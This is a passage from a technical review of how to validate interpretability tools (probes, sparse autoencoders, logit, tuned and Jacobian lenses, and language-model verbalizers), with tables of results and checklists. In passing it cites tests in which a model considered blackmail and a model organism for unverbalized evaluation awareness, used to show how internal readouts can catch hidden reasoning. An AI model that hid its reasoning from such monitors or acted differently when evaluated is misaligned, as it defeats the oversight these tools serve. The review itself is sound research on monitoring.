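| BiasBios: occupation, with gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
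| Amazon: sentiment, with negation | 834 of 1,427 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Amazon: sentiment, with first person | 736 of 1,083 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

In the biographies, 65 of Qwen's 70 extractors were equivalent in accuracy to the best, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Yet changing the subject's gender moved the occupation scores of some of these extractors more than four times as far as those of others. For comparison, placebo edits had a median $|\mathrm{CF}_N|$ between 0.01 and 0.06. Reading Qwen's last token instead of averaging over all tokens widened the range of gender effects among near-best extractors to between 0.10 and 0.74.

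Accuracy doesn't reliably indicate which extractors are less sensitive to the correlated concept. Among extractors within 0.05 of the best AUROC on Gemma, more accurate ones tended to be less sensitive to food in CEBaB (the rank correlation between accuracy and $\mathrm{CF}_N$ was −0.61) but more sensitive to gender in the biographies (+0.38). These extractors are mostly variants of a few methods, so the exact correlations mean little, but the change of sign is enough to show that accuracy can't substitute for measuring sensitivity.

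The two Amazon settings help to show that the dependence comes more from the sample the probe learned from than from the language at large. Negation is more than twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones (64 against 30 percent), while first-person wording is about equally common in both, so probes that picked up whatever naturally accompanies the target should have picked up negation more. But when Klein gave both nuisances the same correlation with sentiment in the training data, the median $\mathrm{CF}_N$ was higher for first person (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06).

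Training on uncorrelated data removed most of the systematic effect. The near-best extractors' $\mathrm{CF}_N$ then stayed within 0.08 of zero for the biographies and both Amazon settings, but it still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 on CEBaB with Qwen. Food edits there still shifted the scores of individual reviews in both directions. These shifts partly cancelled in the signed average, so the median $\mathrm{CF}_N$ was 0.07 while the median $|\mathrm{CF}_N|$ was 0.25.

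### Choosing or repairing a probe

A developer who cannot collect uncorrelated data can still choose more carefully among the available probes. Klein compared the usual choice, the most accurate extractor on development data, with the extractor that had the highest conflict score. Choosing by conflict score requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. A further comparison added nuisance-erased probes to the candidates. To make one, the developer computes the average difference in activations between, say, men and women within each occupation, removes those directions from the activations, and fits a logistic regression. The table gives the $\mathrm{CF}_N$ of the chosen extractor on test data, for Qwen and then Gemma.

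| Setting | Most accurate | Best on conflict cases | Best on conflict cases, with erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| BiasBios | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Amazon, negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Amazon, first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

The average AUROC loss was at most 0.012 for the standard extractors and 0.007 for the erased ones, so there is little reason not to do this. Choosing the extractor with the least leakage worked less well and raised $\mathrm{CF}_N$ in the negation setting. After erasure, a food edit still moved the service score by a third of the gap on CEBaB with Qwen.

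Li and colleagues propose correcting the score instead of the probe. They would rewrite each text to remove the target while keeping everything else, score both versions and subtract. With the mixed score from earlier, a review that praises both the service and the food gets 1.6, and a version without the praise for the service gets 0.6. The difference is 1, and the food's contribution cancels. This works only if the nuisance contributes additively to the score and the rewrite does not change it.

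### Whether the edits change only one thing

A nuisance edit that also changes the target would make a good probe look bad. Klein therefore had two language models judge each pair of texts without knowing which one was edited or what was supposed to change. A nuisance edit counted only if both judges found no change in the target, no other major change in meaning and no loss of fluency. Both also had to find that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where Klein checked this with a word list.

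According to CEBaB's human labels, 94 percent of the pairs the judges accepted were correct, compared with 83 percent of all the pairs they judged. The judges also rejected half of the correct edits. In another check, Klein planted errors in edits that had already passed. Edits with a reversed opinion, a changed occupation or garbled text passed both judges again at most 10 percent of the time. The rate was up to 18 percent for changes in the strength of an opinion and 52 to 88 percent for changes to minor facts.

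Negation was the hardest nuisance to isolate. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but may also make the opinion harsher, and two other language models judged 12 to 22 percent of the accepted negation edits to be faulty. The results for negation are therefore less certain than those for gender, where swapping pronouns and a first name rarely affects the occupation. On CEBaB, the choice of filter changed the size of the effect but hardly changed which extractors were most sensitive. Near-best extractors on Qwen ranged from 0.61 to 1.15 on all human edits and from 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted ones.

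Sometimes the correlated concept can't be edited without changing the rest of a text's meaning. Klein also tested probes for toxic comments, with mentions of Muslims or LGBTQ people as the nuisance, and tried replacing those groups with Christians or straight people. The judges accepted only 13 percent of these swaps. For example, changing the group in a comment about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple changes the comment's claim. Conflict cases, which here are harmless comments that mention these groups and toxic comments that don't, need no edits. The near-best extractors had AUROCs of at least 0.92 for toxicity on ordinary test data, but between 0.29 and 0.43 on conflict cases, where they usually ranked the harmless comments as more toxic than the toxic ones.

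These results all concern linear scores on two mid-sized models, and each covers only the nuisance variable that Klein named. A probe that does not depend on gender may still depend on the biography's length or the hospital's prestige.

### Sparse autoencoders and image models

Tools that search for concepts without labels face the same problem. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with sparse autoencoders on sentences from an artificial grammar, which let the researchers set four concepts exactly: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as science or news). They made positive sentiment and the science domain increasingly correlated in the training data. They scored each tool by correlating its best single output for each concept with the true labels, on test sentences where the concepts were uncorrelated, and averaging over the concepts.

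On Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, probes did better than sparse autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9 between the two concepts in the training data. The probes' scores were steady up to about 0.5 and then declined. One type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of activations, had steady scores even when the two concepts always occurred together. Mueller and colleagues conclude that with the best architecture, spurious correlates may not be a concern unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

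That is too reassuring for anyone who uses probes. Klein's 90 percent agreement is a correlation of 0.8, which is in the range where the probes of Mueller and colleagues had begun to get worse. Their measure is also insensitive to small mixtures. If $T$ and $N$ are balanced and uncorrelated in the test data, the correlation between the score $T+\alpha N$ and the target is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}$$

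This value is 0.86 when $\alpha$ is 0.6 and 0.98 when $\alpha$ is 0.2, so a probe whose occupation score moved by a fifth of the gap whenever the subject's gender changed would lose only 0.02.

Mueller and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they changed the features instead of just reading them. By the usual statistics, most autoencoder features carried information about only one concept, but changing a feature affected several. They set the best feature for a concept to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts changed. Their selectivity score (unrelated to control tasks) divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on the others. It averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and autoencoder, so the side effects together usually outweighed the intended one. Some of this may be due to the size of the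 change, which takes the activations well outside their normal range. The features didn't interfere with each other, since changing two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects.

Image models demonstrate this more plainly, because an experimenter can see what accompanies an object. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes on ResNet50, an image classifier, to detect 148 kinds of object. For each object, such as a horse, they collected pictures without a horse that the probe had misclassified as horse pictures. They then trained a second probe with those mistakes as its positive examples and no pictures of the object itself. The second probes still averaged 74 percent accuracy at detecting the object, compared with 81 percent for the normal probes. The two probes for each object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, whereas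 the probes for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

The mistaken pictures may contain real parts of the concept as well as its surroundings. A cow has legs and fur like a horse, so not all of the 74 percent comes from pastures. Replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones is a better test. This lowered accuracy from 82.9 to 55.1 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Probes trained to match the object's outline fell only from 63.3 to 59.0 percent, so they were better at detecting the object itself, despite being less accurate on the original pictures. But pasting a horse onto an odd background may also disturb the network, in which case even a perfect horse probe would lose some accuracy. Pasting the horse onto a different pasture would serve as a placebo edit, showing how much of the fall comes from the pasting.

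Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that logistic regression probes improved with more training data, but probes based on the difference between class averages did not. If 99 of 100 horse pictures show grass, the one without grass hardly changes the average, but logistic regression can shift its boundary to accommodate it.

### When the model itself mixes the concepts

Everything so far treats dependence on a nuisance as the probe's fault. On CEBaB some of it remained after uncorrelated training, and Klein points to the geometry of the activations. The directions for service and food sentiment had cosine similarities between 0.65 and 0.83. Suppose an activation is $Tu + Nv$ plus noise, where $u$ and $v$ are directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of $c$. Reading along $u$ gives

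$$u\cdot(Tu+Nv) = T + cN$$

so with $c$ at 0.7, a food edit moves the service score by 0.7 of the gap, even though the training data were balanced. A probe can avoid this by reading along the part of $u$ that is perpendicular to $v$. The food then has no effect, but the gap between good and bad service shrinks to $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, or 0.71, of its former size, while the noise stays the same. When the signal is strong, a probe can afford the loss. On Gemma, logistic regression trained on uncorrelated reviews had a $\mathrm{CF}_N$ of almost exactly zero. In Klein's simulations with a weak signal, even logistic regression absorbed the overlap.

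Whether the perpendicular reading is right depends on how the model uses these directions. If later layers read along $u$, the model uses good food as evidence of good service, and a probe with the food component removed no longer measures what the model computes.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found models that mix concepts in this way in *Value Entanglement*. They wrote 68 sentences describing 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, with varying numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of how moral and how grammatical the sentences were correlated at 0.05, while Qwen2.5-7B's correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77. These ratings were made without a probe, so a probe cannot have caused the mixing.

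The activations showed the same pattern. Cho and colleagues computed a direction for grammaticality from sentences with no moral content, such as "I go to the store everyday" and "I goes to the store everyday". At one layer of Qwen, the test sentences' positions along this direction still correlated at 0.75 with their positions along a direction for morality. Moral content affected the grammaticality scores, but grammatical errors did not affect the morality scores.

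When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of the activations while Qwen rated the sentences, its grammar ratings came closer to people's. The same intervention raised the correlation between Qwen's estimates of objects' value and the real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Removing the component did not work reliably, and they do not know why. The mixing also varies between models. The closed models they tested did not mix morality with grammar in their ratings, but GPT-5.4 nano's price ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with people's moral ratings of the sentences.

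To find out whether the probe or the model is responsible, a tester can retrain the probe on data in which grammar and morality are uncorrelated, then ask the model to rate the same edited texts. If the probe's score no longer depends on morality, the old training data caused the dependence. If the dependence persists and the model's own ratings shift in the same direction, the probe may be reporting the model correctly. The result then counts against the claim that the score measures the text's grammar, but the score may still measure what the model treats as grammatical. In that case, erasing morality from the probe would make it better at checking grammar but worse for auditing the model.

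## Validating lenses that read activations as words

A lens isn't trained on labeled examples, so it can't pick up a nuisance variable from an unbalanced training set the way Klein's probes did. Its errors come from the formula that turns activations into word scores and from the person who interprets the resulting list.

### One formula, three ways to fill it in

The logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses all compute

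$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(M_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. Some versions, such as the logit lens in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), also add the model's own offset for each token. The lenses differ in the matrix $M_\ell$ and the offset $b_\ell$.

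| Lens | $M_\ell$ | $b_\ell$ | Fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | $I$, which changes nothing | 0 | None |
| Tuned | $I + A_\ell$ | Learned | Match the model's final output |
| Jacobian | $J_\ell$ | 0 | Average the derivatives of the later layers |

For the tuned lens, training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{final}}\,\|\,p_\ell\bigr)$$

where $p_{\text{final}}$ is the model's output distribution and $p_\ell$ is the lens's. The training text is general-purpose pretraining data, according to *LLM Microscope* (2025).

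The Jacobian lens instead uses

$$J_\ell=\operatorname*{mean}_{p,\;t\le s}\;\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

where $z_s$ is the final vector at position $s$ and $p$ runs over the prompts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues used sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence takes one run of the model, followed by one backward pass for every coordinate of the final vector. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 they took "final" to mean the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

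### One two-step prompt, read by each lens

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100 by depth. On one of their prompts, Sonnet 4.5 had to work out that the subject was Mars, without saying so, and then answer "red".

| Lens | Top-ranked words, from earlier to later layers |
|---|---|
| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |
| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
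| Tuned | "red" from layer 38 onward |

The tuned lens skips the middle step because it is trained to predict the model's output. Suppose one coordinate $x$ of a middle layer is 1 when the model has identified Mars and 0 otherwise. The later layers add $0.6x$ to the final score for "Mars" and switch the score for "red" from 0 to 1 when $x$ exceeds 0.5. A straight line fitted to the final scores has a slope of 0.6 for "Mars" and 1 for "red", so at $x=1$ it ranks "red" first, although this layer represents only Mars. The derivative of the score for "red" is zero at both $x=0$ and $x=1$, because a tiny change in $x$ doesn't cross the threshold. An average of derivatives therefore ranks "Mars" first.

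Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives essentially this explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A fitted map includes whatever the later layers usually compute, while a very small push to the activations barely changes that computation.

Belrose and colleagues argued that because the tuned lens is trained without human labels, nothing in its training pushes it to learn more than the model has learned. That may be true of the model as a whole, but it doesn't justify a claim about one layer, because the lens can produce an answer that the model only computes in later layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix was effectively the identity, and its advantage over the logit lens in predicting the output came from the offset alone.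 The offset is the same for every activation, so this advantage is not evidence of what any particular activation contains.

Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. They counted a word as recovered if it was among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two-step facts and word associations. The tuned lens did worst and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token at the chosen position was a full stop or a line break. However, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. A developer who chose a lens by how well it predicts the output would therefore pick the one that is worst at recovering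 intermediate words.

*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses the tuned lens to look at every layer for the entity that links the two steps of a question. If the lens doesn't list the entity, the answer may have pushed it off the list. In Gurnee and colleagues' examples, "Mars" appeared in the tuned lens's list at some layers, but below "red".

The comparison doesn't show why the Jacobian lens succeeds, because that lens differs from the tuned lens both in using derivatives and in including effects on later tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe their results as fairly consistent across different ways of constructing the lens. Nanda interprets the same tests as showing that a Jacobian lens restricted to the current token only mildly outperforms the logit lens, and that most of the gain comes from future tokens. This would make sense for a fact such as Michael Jordan's sport, which a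 model retrieves at "Jordan" but may not output until several words later.

### What the swap experiments could have refuted

Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens by editing activations. They told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When it was about to answer "Soccer", they swapped how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" lens vectors the activation contained:

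$$h' = h + V\bigl(\sigma(c)-c\bigr), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The columns of $V$ are the two lens vectors, $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the amount of each vector in the activation $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If $c$ is (3, 0.5), it becomes (0.5, 3), and the rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model output "Rugby".

They repeated the experiment with concept vectors built without the lens. They asked the model to talk about each concept, recorded the activation just before its reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each resulting vector into a part inside the lens's space, which was a sum of 16 lens vectors with positive weights, and the remainder outside it. The table shows how often the substitute reached the model's top five answers across fourteen categories.

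| What they swapped | Substitute in the top five |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the lens's space | 59% |
| Part outside | 5% |

This result partly follows from how the lens is built. The lens vector for "Rugby" is the direction that, on average, most raises the model's score for "Rugby", so adding it should make that answer more likely. The experiment could still have failed, because a swap is much larger than the tiny changes that derivatives describe, and a direction that works on average may not work on a particular prompt. The 88 percent success rate is therefore mainly evidence that the linear approximation holds.

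The method also produces part of the gap between 59 and 5 percent. Subtracting the best-fitting lens vectors leaves an outside part that is nearly perpendicular to them. A push perpendicular to the "Rugby" vector has almost no effect on the "Rugby" score on average, at least to first order. Gurnee and colleagues also scaled all the changes to the same size. The inside part held only 6 to 7 percent of a typical concept vector's variance, so the outside part was originally almost four times as long. The result therefore compares two directions and doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural size.

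To test whether the outside part acted through the lens's space, they repeated its swap while holding the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, and the effect fell to zero. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because they held the coordinates fixed at every layer. In the last few layers, a word's lens vector is almost the same as the direction the model uses to compute that word's score, so fixing the word's coordinate there would stop the model from outputting the word regardless of how the concept had reached those layers.

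Swapping an intermediate step is a better test. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector, the answer became 6. The "ant" vector is defined by its effect on the word "ant", which doesn't require the model to answer 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent on Haiku 4.5.

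The "ant" vector might still contain a little of the "6" vector. If so, swapping the intermediate and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect about 17 percent earlier. A repeat of the test used 90 prompts and vectors for the intermediate built without the lens. Swapping the part of the vector inside the lens's space changed the answer on 61 percent of prompts, and swapping the part outside it changed the answer on 28 percent. The 28 percent fell to 6 percent when the intermediate's lens coordinates were held fixed. This result is more informative than the earlier one, because holding "spider" fixed doesn't directly prevent the model from saying 6.

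Another experiment shows that the swaps do more than push the model toward particular words. After reading a Spanish passage with "Spanish" swapped for "French" in its activations, the model identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

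Replication on another model has had mixed results. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia fitted a Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6 27B with 25 prompts. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and typos, but not for poetry or arithmetic, and they suspect that either their own errors or the model's weaker abilities explain the failures. For two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda thinks this happened because their questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be related in a simple way. The results on those questions don't rule out that the intermediate's vector already contained the answer.

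### Which features survive the averaging

An average of derivatives favours some features over others, whatever the model is doing with them. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, by Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues, expresses this preference as a product. For a direction $v$ of length 1,

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect of a small push along $v$. The other two factors run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent that effect is, $\rho_\tau$ across later token positions and $\rho_c$ across contexts. Suppose a push along one direction always changes the final vector by 10 units, but in half of all contexts the change has the opposite sign. The changes cancel, so the lens misses this direction, though it can detect one whose effect is always 1 unit with the same sign.

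A document's topic should show up well in the lens's output because its effect is steady from one token to the next, but a word's grammatical type should not, because it changes quickly. An instruction such as "today is opposite day" reverses what other features do, so features whose effects depend on such instructions will tend to cancel out.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained to track several hidden variables. They could set each variable's persistence, speed of change and dependence on context. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in every run that varied persistence and in nearly every run that varied speed. The test of context dependence was noisier, and some of the lens's directions matched other information in the task. In four open language models, the lens's directions had larger and steadier effects than random ones. But in these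 experiments, the lens was fitted on one dataset and read one layer of each model.

They also prove that a direction the lens selects can account for almost any share of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that the lens's space never accounted for more than 10 percent of it. On this theory, that figure isn't evidence for or against the lens, because the lens doesn't select directions by variance.

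A lens can miss information that the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of a fixed width and asked it to continue. The model broke its lines in about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but no number words appeared in the lens readout. When they asked how many characters a line had, number words appeared. The lack of number words in the first readout would therefore have been poor evidence that the model wasn't counting.

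*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) connects the Jacobian lens to ordinary regression. It shows that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the slope of the best linear prediction of the average final vector. In the Mars example, if $x$ were normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, many values would lie near the threshold, so the average derivative for "red" would be 0.80. This equals the fitted slope, and both methods would rank "red" above "Mars". The Jacobian lens avoids skipping ahead in the original example only because $x$ is always 0 or 1.

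Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, since a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues measured the error this causes in Qwen3-8B, along with the error from nonlinearity. Both were largest in the early layers, which they use to explain the lens's poor readouts there. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers lacks concepts the model could put into words or the lens just can't read them, so a blank readout from those layers is weak evidence about the model.

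Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. When they rebuilt the lens from only the 20 percent of pairs with the largest derivatives, their count of recovered intermediates rose from 18.7 to 22.1. With only the top 1 percent, it fell to 16.5. The count is the number of layers and positions where a wanted word is in the top ten. It has no penalty for unwanted words, so it can't establish which version is more accurate. But the choice of which derivatives to average changes the result, so researchers should report it as part of the instrument.

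### Concepts without a word of their own

All three lenses score single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that "black hole" and "black coffee" share the token "black", and that averaging token vectors gives "black hole" and "hole black" the same result. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 considered blackmail, the Jacobian lens's top entries included "black" and "ext". A reader who doesn't already suspect blackmail or extortion might not recognise these as parts of those words.

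Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens to handle words that span several tokens. For each of about 12,700 words, they collected passages that end just before the word would appear, and used the average activation to compute a direction for that word. They tested the lens on 126 two-step prompts, where the model has to work out an intermediate answer before the final one. The Jacobian lens got much worse as the intermediate answer grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed roughly constant. But the template lens is fitted to upcoming words, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes returns the final answer instead of the intermediate one. It also ranked a few irrelevant words highly on many transcripts.

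A lens's vocabulary matters even more for images. Models that accept pictures convert each patch of the image into a vector that the language model processes like a token. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such models, using GPT-5 to judge whether any of a lens's top five words fitted the patch. The logit lens gave a fitting word for 24 percent of patches. A lens that compared each patch with the activations of words in about three million image captions did so for 68 percent, so the logit lens missed most of what another method could read. However, the captions are full of words for visible things, and some of these would fit almost any picture. Judging the same words against a different picture would show how many matches are due to chance.

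### A checklist for a lens

1. Choose the concepts and their words before looking at any readout. With 25 layers and ten words from each, a single token position yields up to 250 words, enough to suggest many stories. The word list can also decide the result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the Jacobian lens to predict whether a model would produce a particular marker. Taking the median over four benchmarks, a list from Anthropic had an AUROC of 0.531, barely better than guessing, and a longer list reached 0.717. Where the intermediate value is known, as in the polynomial problems of *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, the tester can record the probability that the lens gives to that value and needn't search the list at all.

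2. Test on held-out prompts. These should play no part in fitting the lens or in choosing its layers, cut-offs and word lists. The rule for a match also has to be fixed beforehand. On word associations, Nanda's group got poor scores but counted the replication as a success after looking at examples, because related words ranked much higher than others. Their test accepted only one correct word per prompt, so the judgement may be fair, but a list of acceptable words drawn up in advance would have been more convincing.

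3. Refit the lens on other text. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten sequences were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two, and that changing which text or positions they averaged over brought no meaningful improvement. Similar average scores don't guarantee similar readouts, however. A tester should fit the lens on two separate samples, and on another kind of text such as code, and check whether the same words come out on the same prompts.

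4. Run a shuffled control and an untrained one. To shuffle, pair each prompt's readout with the intermediate from another prompt and count the matches. The need for this is clear from *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), which looked for suppressed words on 25 prompts, 18 of them from one category. In the first 35 percent of layers, the Jacobian lens found 14 and the logit lens 12, although Gurnee and colleagues saw mostly noise at such depths in Sonnet 4.5. For the untrained control, keep the model's token vectors but randomise the layers between them, then refit the lens. Prompts need a control for echoes as well. When Gurnee and colleagues told models to concentrate on something while copying a sentence, the word appeared in the lens, but merely mentioning it had nearly the same effect. A better design names both alternatives. In one of their tests, the prompt mentioned both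 repeating and switching a choice, and only the appropriate one appeared strongly.

5. Count misses and false alarms as well as hits, and leave out checks that can't fail. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the logit lens matches the model's output over 99 percent of the time at the final layer, but rightly labels this a tautology. At middle layers, the lens agreed with Patchscopes, which has a language model describe activations, on 75.6 percent of reasoning steps. In all the other cases, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not. These may be misses by the lens, or Patchscopes may have worked out the answer itself. Failed interventions belong in the count too. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in prompts that asked various questions about them, the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and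 in 101 at double strength. Most failures came where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, and number words did worst. The model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them in directions that don't match their tokens.

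## Validating readouts that are themselves language models

A verbalizer describes an activation in sentences, whereas a lens returns a list of words for the user to interpret. Because the interpreting happens inside the verbalizer, nobody can see which parts of its answer came from the activation. Patchscopes, LatentQA, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) all have this problem, though they are built and trained differently.

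### How each tool turns an activation into text

Patchscopes needs no training. The user writes a prompt that stops where the answer should come, such as "The name of the city is". While a language model processes this prompt, the software replaces one of its activations with an activation from the target model, and the language model continues the text. If the two are not copies of the same model, researchers first have to fit an affine map from one model's activations to the other's.

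Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains the verbalizer on questions with known answers. For example, they give the target model a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate and record its activations during the conversation. They then insert these activations into the verbalizer and train it to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?", using the instruction as the source of the correct answer.

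Activation oracles use the same idea with more varied training. Karvonen and colleagues add each target activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at a placeholder token:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length. In trials that overwrote $h_i$ instead, the activations at the placeholders grew up to 100,000-fold during training. In about 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the activations. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, and 64,000 come from LatentQA. All the training activations come from the original model, even when the oracle is later used to read a fine-tuned copy.

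The two models in an NLA both start as copies of the target: the activation verbalizer (AV), which writes an explanation $z$ of an activation $h$, and the activation reconstructor (AR), which rebuilds $h$ from $z$. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that untrained copies produced nonsense, so they gave both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and described what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the AV to write these descriptions from the activations, and the AR to do the reverse. After that, reinforcement learning rewarded the AV for explanations that led to a close reconstruction:

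$$r(h,z) = -\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

The measure of success is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions explain. Always predicting the average activation would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

### Three sources of a correct answer

When a verbalizer correctly names Alice's country, the answer may come from the target model's state. The verbalizer may instead have recovered only the input text and added its own knowledge, or named a common country without using the activation.

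Li and colleagues tested these possibilities on a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. The benchmark has six kinds of question, including which currency a country uses and which constellation a star is in. They used Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer. As a baseline, they gave the same model the original text and the question, without any activations.

They also trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They applied it to the activations from layer 15 and gave only the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. Llama's answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens.

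| Accuracy | Currency | Food's country | Athlete's position | Athlete's sport | Product's maker | Constellation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA-tuned verbalizer | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Patchscopes | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Original text only | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Reconstructed text only | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.64 |

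On average, the tuned verbalizer did no better than a model given no activations. With Ministral 8B in both roles, the verbalizer scored 0.61, against 0.68 for the model without activations. The reconstructed text worked as well as the original, so the activations held enough of the wording for a verbalizer to answer from reconstructed text.

The comparison shows that a high score on this benchmark isn't enough to establish that a verbalizer reads anything beyond the text. It doesn't prove that the tuned verbalizer used only the text, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways, and the verbalizer beat the text-only baseline by 7 to 8 points on the two questions about athletes. That lead is hard to interpret, because LatentQA training teaches short answers, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before naming the sport.

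The scoring for Patchscopes is lenient. Li and colleagues followed earlier practice: they inserted the activation at each of the verbalizer's 32 layers in turn and counted a success if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. With activations from layer 15 and a single output, the mean score fell to about 0.1.

### Facts taught to only one of the models

Li and colleagues built a dataset called PersonaQA to separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's. They invented people, each with a country, a sport, and a favourite food, drink, music genre and board game, and fine-tuned Llama on biographies and interviews about them. They made three versions of the dataset.

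In the first version, each person's attributes matched the stereotypes associated with their name. The tuned verbalizer named the right country 72 percent of the time, although it had not been trained on facts about these people. A text-only model reached 36 percent by relying on the names. When Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes among the people and retrained the target, the verbalizer's accuracy for countries fell to 3 percent. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was mostly inferring attributes from the names.

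In the third version, both the names and the attributes were invented. Both tools scored 0.00 on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts. Li and colleagues then built a larger set of 200 invented people, with at most ten possible values per attribute. They taught these facts first to both the target and the verbalizer, and then to the verbalizer alone. The table gives the range over the six attributes, with the mean in brackets.

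| Which model learned the invented facts | Tuned verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only (original set) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both (larger set) | 0.15 to 0.33 (0.24) | 0.18 to 0.47 (0.35) |
| Verbalizer only (larger set) | 0.12 to 0.45 (0.27) | 0.24 to 0.50 (0.37) |

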